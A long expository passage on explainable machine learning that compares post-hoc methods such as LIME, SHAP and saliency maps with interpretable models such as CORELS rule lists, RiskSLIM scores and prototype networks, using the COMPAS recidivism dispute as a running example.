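$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

D measures the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for a word means that, among inputs like this one, the black box tends to give a higher score when the word is present.

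In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it had 94% held-out accuracy. For one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME's explanation revealed this shortcut, which raised the held-out accuracy because the held-out messages came from the same collection.

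A linear surrogate can't represent everything a black box might do. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A list of image patches can't explain this label, because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture. LIME also draws its variants of the input at random, so its explanations are estimates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook their uncertainty.

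### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory. Let v(S) be the prediction we would expect for a person if we knew only the features in the set S. With M features in total, feature i receives

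$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when we learn feature i after the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. So a feature's SHAP value is its average effect on the expected prediction over all orders.

A hypothetical model predicts a person's risk of being arrested again from two features, age and earlier arrests. The predicted risk is 10% for older people with no earlier arrests, 20% for older people with earlier arrests, 30% for young people with no earlier arrests and 60% for young people with earlier arrests. If the four groups are equally large, the average prediction is 30%. SHAP has to explain why the prediction for a young person with earlier arrests is 30 points higher.

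If we know only that the person is young, the expected prediction is the average of 30% and 60%, or 45%. If we know only about the arrests, it is the average of 20% and 60%, or 40%.

| Order in which we learn the features | Points for being young | Points for earlier arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 45 − 30 = 15 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Arrests first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17.5 | 12.5 |

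The two values add up to 30 points, as they should, but a reader can't tell from them that youth and earlier arrests together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 70 trillion sets S, so software usually has to approximate the values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after somebody has chosen v, and that this choice affects the result. The proof therefore does not show that SHAP values are the correct explanation, though software vendors could easily present it that way.

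Suppose a second model does not use ethnicity and predicts a 60% risk for anyone with earlier arrests and 20% for everyone else. Half the population belongs to ethnic group A, where 70% of people have earlier arrests, and half to group B, where 30% do. How much of the prediction for a person in group A with earlier arrests is due to their group?

One way to define v is to average the model's predictions over people who share the known features. This measures how much a feature reveals about the prediction. Learning that someone is in group A raises the expected prediction from 40% to 48%, and group membership has a SHAP value of 4 points. The other way is to fill in the unknown features from the whole population, as if they were independent of the known ones. Group membership then has a SHAP value of zero, because this version measures what the model does with the feature. Lundberg and Lee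 define SHAP in the first way but often assume independence to simplify the calculation. A judge who saw "group A: +4" would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model uses ethnicity.

### Saliency maps

For images, developers often use saliency maps, a kind of heat map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much a network's score for a category would change if each pixel changed very slightly. If S_c(I) is the score of category c for image I, and I₀ is the image to explain, then near I₀

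$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b \qquad \text{with} \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The list w contains one slope for each colour value of each pixel. A computer finds all of them in a single backward pass through the network, using the same technique used in training. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest slope at each pixel, ignoring sign. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore affect the score strongly, but the map does not show whether the change would raise or lower it.

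These maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses one of the network's last layers, where each channel responds to a visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each channel affects the score, uses those strengths as weights to sum the channels at each location, and keeps only the positive sums. The resulting map is smoother but coarser, because the late layers have far fewer locations than the image has pixels.

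### Rudin's objections

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. So if there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

A surrogate's fidelity is how often its outputs agree with those of the black box. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the black box on one prediction in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This goes a little too far, because a user can run both models on the case at hand and discard the explanation if they disagree.

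High average fidelity can also hide where a surrogate and a black box disagree. Suppose they agree on 9,800 of 10,000 people, which is a fidelity of 98%. All 200 disagreements could fall within a subgroup of 300 people, such as patients with a rare disease. Fidelity would then be 33% in the subgroup and 100% for everyone else. An auditor who checked 100 people at random would expect to find only three members of the subgroup and two disagreements, too few to notice the pattern.

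An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the model performs. Rudin's strongest point is that two models can agree on every person and still use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A surrogate might reproduce most of its predictions with a rule based on race. The rule would have high fidelity because it matches those predictions, but it would be unfaithful because the model does not use race. The reverse error seems just as possible, since a surrogate could use age and criminal history to imitate a model that does use race, and so hide the model's use of race. Comparing outputs on ordinary cases can't rule out either error. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

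Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the category "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. A saliency map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct category, so readers might not know that the map for a wrong category looks equally convincing.

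People who use an explained black box have to troubleshoot both the black box and its explanation. When Zech saw a bright patch at the lower edge of an X-ray, the network might have been using the edge, or the heat map might have been misleading. This ambiguity would not arise with an additive model, because people can read the model directly.

### COMPAS and ProPublica

The best-known dispute over such an explanation concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. American courts use it when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe, collects 137 pieces of information about each defendant and keeps the formula secret.

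In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a linear model fitted to the scores as a surrogate for COMPAS. The model's inputs included race, age and criminal history, and race had a large and statistically significant coefficient. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories.

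*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the coefficient but rejects the conclusion. It first examines how COMPAS uses age. The lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier offences, lie on a curve. They would lie on a straight line if each extra year lowered the score by a fixed amount, as it does according to Northpointe's documentation. On the curve for the general score, each year lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

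A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest people. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than White defendants, so fitting a straight line for age can produce a positive coefficient for race that makes up part of the shortfall. That coefficient would come from ProPublica's assumption about age, not from anything in COMPAS.

The researchers next subtracted the curve for age and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. For every model that used race, they found one without race that was almost as accurate, so surrogates can be underspecified, like the models they imitate. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

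ProPublica can reasonably respond that it also compared error rates and found that they differed between Black and White defendants. This comparison needs only the scores and later records, so it does not depend on how COMPAS works. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-risk software likewise did not depend on how that software works. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's findings, using a different definition of fairness. Rudin and colleagues reply that the error rates don't account for age and criminal history, and that a model based on age alone would be equally "unfair" by this measure. But someone who thinks courts should not wrongly label one group as dangerous more often than another may not care which input causes the difference.

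The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues is also an explanation of a black box, and they acknowledge that only Northpointe could verify it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, some of which could act as proxies for race or poverty. Adding race reduced the prediction error in all eight of their comparisons, though only by 1.5% to 3%. They show that ProPublica's coefficient does not establish that COMPAS uses race, but they do not show that COMPAS treats Black and White defendants alike.

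Rudin proposes that secret models no longer be used for such decisions. She notes that COMPAS seems simple enough to understand if Northpointe published it, and that a rule list based on age, sex and earlier offences is about as accurate. Publishing COMPAS would show whether race is an input and how the score varies with age. Judges would also see that the score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, which Rudin suspects many do not know.

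Secrecy also makes mistakes in the data harder to correct. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly and the errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

The 1% error rate is Rudin's assumption, not a measurement, and many errors would not affect the result. Each of the two main scores depends on 26 questionnaire items and two ages, according to the documentation that Rudin and colleagues summarize. At that rate, the chance of at least one error among those 28 entries is about 25%, which is still high for a score that can help keep someone in prison. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long or violent records who had the lowest possible score, but could not tell whether anyone had made a mistake.

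Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula. A post-hoc explanation might not have helped him. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic.

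### Testing saliency maps on untrained networks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights in image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

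Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomized the whole network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A developer could not use such a map to debug a model, because it would look much the same whether the model was good or useless.

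Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomization, its map of a bird still looked like a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have accepted it, so Adebayo and colleagues warn against choosing a method because its maps look sensible.

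*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Whether a method passes the test therefore depends partly on the images. These results weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the warning about judging maps by eye. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the network and still describe it badly.

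### When explanation methods disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

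Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One of their models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where every word is a feature. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

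When two explanations disagree, both may still be true, since the two methods may measure different things. But someone who wants a particular answer can look for a method that gives it. Krishna and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who found that LIME and SHAP can be deliberately manipulated in ways that could make a biased model look fair. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they resolve disagreements, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary habit, such as relying on a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

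### Impossibility results

People often want to know how a model's output would change if an input changed, such as whether an applicant's score would go up if their income did, or whether a network's output depends on a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot answer such questions reliably for models as flexible as neural networks.

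A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so if a model has only one feature, that feature receives the whole difference. Suppose two lenders' models use only income and both score an applicant 10 points above average. Near the applicant's income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Income's SHAP value is +10 in both models, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether earning slightly more would help.

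The theorem extends this to many features. Imagine a test that looks only at the attribution, meaning the list of SHAP values or similar numbers, and decides which of two behaviours the model has near a given case. Its specificity is the rate at which it correctly recognizes the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the rate for the second, each taken over the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

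A coin toss already reaches this bound, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up in this way and which treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of individual features. It assumes that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

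A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the explanations predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. On tabular data, simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests changed single pixels, and people usually ask about larger regions.

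Feature scores can also be wrong for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one family of short formulas with a single feature, the SHAP value has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases, meaning that it is positive where a slight increase in the feature would lower the output, or negative where it would raise the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a more positive result for methods that score groups of features.

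### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to use it to predict the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested SHAP and LIME this way in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. For each feature, they averaged the SHAP or LIME values of cases with similar values of that feature to get a curve, then added up the curves to predict the model's output for new cases. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the predictions from SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 54% for LIME. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale, and rescaling them raised its figure to 76%.

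These figures measure fidelity, and one of the paper's own checks shows that they may be weak evidence of faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer also built curves directly from the models' outputs, without using an explanation method or examining how the models use their features. After rescaling, these curves accounted for 78% of the variation, compared with 82% for SHAP's.

The researchers also damaged explanations on purpose to test which quality measures would detect the damage. A measure called infidelity failed to detect explanations whose values they had shuffled. Two others, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few features, rated the damaged versions better than the originals. A vendor's claim that an explanation "scored well" may therefore be very weak evidence that the explanation is good.

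A sum of curves cannot capture interactions, such as the extra risk for young people with earlier arrests in the example above. On the classification tasks, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 for the real outcomes, and the predictions rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895. An additive model trained directly on the data, with curves that people can read, had 0.900. People who look only at the SHAP curves thus learn about as much as they would from the additive model, but they miss the interactions that give the black box its remaining advantage. This supports Rudin's view that explanations often omit what makes the black box different.

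### Explanations that answer a narrower question

Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would replace the model applies to surrogates meant to imitate the whole model, not to every explanation. A statement can leave out most of a model and still be true, just as a street map can be correct without showing building heights. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful. They ask instead that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case it explains, and they suggest measuring how closely it matches and showing users the result.

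Some explanations answer a specific question exactly. A gradient gives the true effect of a very small change in an input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to such a change, which SHAP cannot guarantee. A lender can check the statement "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" by rerunning the model with the lower debt. Even when such a statement is true, there are good reasons to want more. Rudin objects that it doesn't show how to combine the model's output with information the model lacks, and that the smallest sufficient change differs from person to person.

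Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output cannot change faster than its inputs do, and we want to know whether altering one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect about 92% of the time. They estimate that detecting an effect of changing ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials. This is slow but feasible for a computer, and the user does not have to trust a surrogate.

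A hospital could test whether the word "portable" printed on an X-ray affects the network's prediction by covering the word and running the network again. If the predicted risk fell from 60% to 20%, the word affected that prediction. The hospital would have to repeat the test on other images before drawing a general conclusion, and somebody would first have to suspect that the word matters. LIME or a heat map can suggest what to cover. These explanations can be useful for this even if they are sometimes wrong, because the hospital can check each suggestion against the model.

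## Interpretable models and how they are built

If people can read a model directly, they don't have to check a separate explanation against it. But such a model is harder to build than a black box. Rudin points out that explanation methods mostly rely on derivatives, which computers calculate quickly, while limits on a model's size or form create search problems that can take impractically long to solve. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because it costs less than using a flawed model.

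### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin's example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
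3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule applies to a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences, so the model predicts that he will be arrested. None of the first three rules applies to a 45-year-old woman with three earlier offences, because the third rule requires at least four, so the model predicts no arrest. A judge can see at once that the man's age and sex alone decided his result, and that a 19-year-old woman with the same record would get the opposite prediction.

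An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this list from data. It solves a special case of a problem that Rudin writes for any family F of logical models:

$$\min_{f \in F}\left(\frac{\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)\right)$$

Here n is the number of training cases, and the size of a rule list is its number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point, which means at least 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000 training cases.

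*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) explains how CORELS finds the best rule list without trying every one. CORELS starts with a set of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and builds lists one rule at a time. The first rule that applies to a case decides its prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The total for any list is therefore at least the number of mistakes made by its opening rules, plus λ for each of those rules.

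Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, for a total of 0.36. If the first two rules of another list misclassify 35% of all the cases, its total will be at least 0.37 however it continues, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules. It also discards any list with a rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the cases, because such a rule adds λ to the total but can't lower the error by that much. If several lists begin with the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the best order. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) adds that CORELS can explore the lists in several sequences, all of which reach the same optimal total given enough time and memory.

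Angelino and colleagues timed the search on records of 29,595 people whom New York police had stopped and searched or frisked. The task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

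The 46 candidate conditions can form about 10⁵⁸ ordered lists. With λ at 0.01, CORELS calculated the lower limit for about 7.5 million openings and ruled out the rest. Most of the time went into proving that no better list existed. If the model performs badly, this proof shows that the fault lies in the data, the candidate conditions or the limit on size, not in the search.

The search quickly gets harder as lists grow. Each extra rule multiplies the maximum number of lists by the number of conditions times the number of labels, according to the formula in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022). With 300 conditions and two labels, that is a factor of 600. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) used extensions of CORELS with up to 300 candidate conditions and 208,358 survey records, and stopped each search after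 five minutes. A search that runs out of time still returns the best list it has found, but without proof that no better list exists. These figures therefore show the problem sizes researchers now attempt, and certifying the best list at that size may take longer.

Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with recidivism rule lists almost identical to Rudin's example, using records of 6,907 Broward County defendants. Each test held out a different tenth of the records. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of defendants and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one tenth to another, so neither was clearly better. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 54%.

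In an early version of this experiment, CORELS was allowed to use race, but none of the best lists did. The lists still had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones, as did COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this happens because Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for White defendants. A readable model can still be unfair, but people can at least argue about the features that cause the difference.

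Rule lists have other weaknesses. Their predictions change abruptly. The prediction for the 19-year-old man would change from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday if he committed no offences before then. Like accuracy, the objective counts all errors equally. It also excludes rules for small groups. With λ at 0.01, a dangerous drug reaction that affects one patient in 200 can never have its own rule. Lowering λ would allow one, but Angelino and colleagues found that the lists then became longer and varied more with the training data.

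Decision trees are closely related to rule lists. Any rule list can be written as a tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Standard tree algorithms, such as CART, are greedy, meaning they choose the best single question first and never reconsider it, so they can miss two questions that are useful only together. Rudin says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. A tree that large may still give each defendant a short reason, since only one path applies to each person, but an auditor would have to check every path.

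### Scoring systems

Doctors and courts have long used scoring systems, which add up a few small whole numbers. A panel of experts wrote a well-known system for stroke risk that gives two points for an earlier stroke and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. In 1928 the criminologist Ernest Burgess devised a system for parole that included points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

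Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm called RiskSLIM that chooses both the features and the points from data. Let x_ij be the value of feature j for person i, and let y_i be +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers b that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0] \qquad \text{with} \qquad s_i=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j x_{ij}$$

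The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong class. The second part adds a penalty of λ for every feature with non-zero points. The points b_j must lie in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

| Feature | Points |
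|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 |
| An earlier arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a man leaves prison at 42 with six earlier arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two arrests, another for having at least five and a third for the ordinance, and loses one for his age. His total is 2, so his predicted risk is 73.1%. He could work this out himself, and could also work out that if the ordinance arrest turned out to be a clerical error but his other five arrests stood, his total would be 1 and his risk 50%.

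Building a score by rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression can work poorly. On the data behind this example, with at most five features allowed, Ustun and Rudin found that rounding removed all but one feature and gave an AUC of 0.555, barely above chance, compared with 0.699 for RiskSLIM. Giving each chosen feature plus or minus one point raised the AUC to 0.698, but the predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 21.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. Errors that large would badly mislead a court that relied on the percentages, though a court that only ranked prisoners might not notice them.

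There are about 171 billion ways to pick five of 48 features and give each a score between −5 and 5. RiskSLIM avoids checking them all by using the shape of the logistic loss, which curves upwards like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point never rises above it, so a set of these planes gives a lower limit on the loss that is quick to calculate. The algorithm repeatedly splits the possible scores into regions and discards any region whose lower limit is higher than the loss of the best model found so far.

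Given at most 20 minutes on each of six datasets, RiskSLIM proved its five-feature score optimal on two, one about breast cancer and one about poisonous mushrooms. For rearrest it left a gap of 3.9%, so a better score could lower the objective by at most that much. For spam emails the gap was 27.8%. More cases add little difficulty, because the running time grows only in proportion to their number. Correlated features are a bigger problem, because they make many different scores almost equally good and the algorithm has to rule out each one.

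Ustun and Rudin also worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 recordings of brain activity. The doctors wanted no more than four features and did not want the score to contradict medical knowledge, for example by assigning a lower risk to patients because they had had earlier seizures. RiskSLIM found the best score that met all their requirements, with an AUC of 0.801. The rounding methods that met the requirements reached about 0.75 at most, so doctors who had tried only those methods might have blamed their own requirements for the poor result. A regression with 26 features did better than the RiskSLIM score, with an AUC of 0.845. The doctors decided against allowing a fifth feature, which raised the AUC only to 0.816 and would have made the score slower to use.

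Whole-number points also limit what a score can express. In RiskSLIM, each point multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7, so a feature that raises the odds by 30% must either get no points or count for far too much. Another limit is that the points are only added together. If being young raised the risk much more for people with many earlier arrests, the score would miss this unless someone had created a feature for the combination.

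### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

An additive model replaces the points with curves. The pneumonia model that revealed the asthma rule is an additive model. It adds up one curve for each feature, called a shape function, and one term for each chosen pair of features. For example, a curve can show risk rising with age up to 70, leveling off, and then rising again. People usually view a pairwise term as a heat map.

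We read a prediction by looking up each contribution to the log-odds and adding them to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is −2.1 and, for one patient, age adds 0.9, blood pressure adds 0.4, and the combination of the two adds another 0.2. The total is −0.6, which corresponds to a risk of about 35%.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a popular way to train such models that Microsoft Research developed. The algorithm starts with a flat curve for each feature. It fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one feature alone, adds the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves to the next feature, cycling through them all many times. Each final curve is the sum of many trees, but because each tree used a single feature, the computer can store the curve as a simple lookup table. The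 algorithm also detects useful pairs of features, and it averages models trained on different subsamples to make the curves more stable. It does not prove that the result is the best possible additive model. Rudin suggests that methods like those for scoring systems could optimize additive models as well.

Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. In the extreme case, two blood tests always give the same reading x. We can then add any curve h to one shape function and subtract it from the other without changing a single prediction:

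$$f_1(x)+f_2(x)=\big[f_1(x)+h(x)\big]+\big[f_2(x)-h(x)\big]$$

If a high reading adds 1.0 to the log-odds in total, the two graphs might show 0.5 each, or 1.5 and −0.5. In the second case, a doctor who looked only at the graph showing −0.5 would think a high reading protects patients. Liyanage and Thayasivam say that taking features in turn reduces the effects of such correlations. This method may well split the effect more evenly, but each graph would then show only about half of it.

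In their own experiment, they trained a boosting machine to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, then chose new training settings that penalized differences between its predictions for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. But sex's lower ranking doesn't rule out that the model still treats men and women differently through related features such as occupation.

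The number of graphs is another limit. Forty-six features allow 1,035 pairs, and the pneumonia model was manageable partly because it used only ten of them. To see the full effect of age, a doctor has to combine the age curve with every heat map that includes age.

### Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

None of these models works well on raw images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A rule such as "if pixel 4,812 is dark" would be short but useless. To address this, Rudin defines interpretability for images by how people explain images to each other, often by pointing to a part and comparing it with something familiar.

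ProtoPNet, which Rudin developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others, is a neural network that makes this kind of comparison. Its early layers are those of an ordinary image network and turn each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, z. A further layer stores prototypes, which are the corresponding lists for patches of training images, such as the head of a particular clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how close each patch is to each prototype p_j, keeps the best match, and adds up the matches to get a score for category c:

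$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_z\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is large when the distance between z and p_j is small, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight w_cj sets how much prototype j counts for the category. During training, the network learns to label images correctly and to keep patches close to prototypes of their own category and away from prototypes of other categories. The software explains a prediction by showing the matching patches next to the prototypes. In Rudin's example, the network compares a bird's head, throat, feathers and belly with those of known clay-colored sparrows.

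Rudin emphasizes that these comparisons are the model's actual computations, not an explanation added afterwards. The model does compute its final sum from them, but critics object that similarity inside the network need not match similarity to people. The network measures the distance between lists of numbers, which come from layers that are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. Two patches that look alike to us may be far apart for the network because the lighting differs, or close for a reason we can't see. A prototype network trained on Zech's chest X-rays could match one cloudy lung with another because both images came from the same scanner, and a doctor comparing the two patches would probably assume that the cloudiness explained the match.

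A concept bottleneck deals with this by making the network commit to named concepts. One part, g, looks at an X-ray and estimates, for example, whether there is fluid around the lung and whether the heart is enlarged. A second part, usually a simple one, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Developers can train both together by minimizing

$$\text{loss on the diagnosis}+\lambda\sum_k \text{loss on concept } k$$

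A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes, which ProtoPNet does not allow as directly. However, someone has to choose the concepts and label them in thousands of training images. If the list omits a sign that matters, the diagnosis gets worse. The network may also encode the missing information in its estimates of the listed concepts. An estimate of 0.62 instead of 0.61 for "enlarged heart" means nothing to a doctor, but the difference could partly reflect which scanner took the image. Rounding the estimates to yes or no would remove most of this leakage, but would probably also lower accuracy.

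### Hybrids that send some cases to a black box

Some developers use readable rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues show an example trained on the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant has no earlier crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five and is 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
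4. Otherwise, use a random forest (the black box).

The third rule covers the 45-year-old woman with three offences, so she can see why she got her prediction. None of the rules covers defendants under 24, so the random forest makes the predictions for all of them, including the 19-year-old man, and they can't see the reasons.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested how often this kind of inequality occurs. They applied four methods for building hybrids to the Broward data and two American datasets on income and employment. To avoid relying on one arbitrary model, they retrained each configuration on 1,000 random resamples of its training data and kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best. They then measured the share of each group that received a prediction from the rules, and the difference between the highest and lowest shares. In several cases the difference was close to 100 percentage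 points, which means that nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and almost nobody in another did. With one of the methods, Black defendants in Broward County were generally less likely than other defendants to get a readable decision.

The differences tended to be largest when the rules handled between 25% and 75% of cases. This is expected, because a model that sends almost everyone to the same component cannot treat groups very differently. Hybrids are also most useful in this range. Within it, whether a particular person got a readable decision often depended on which of several equally accurate models the developers happened to train.

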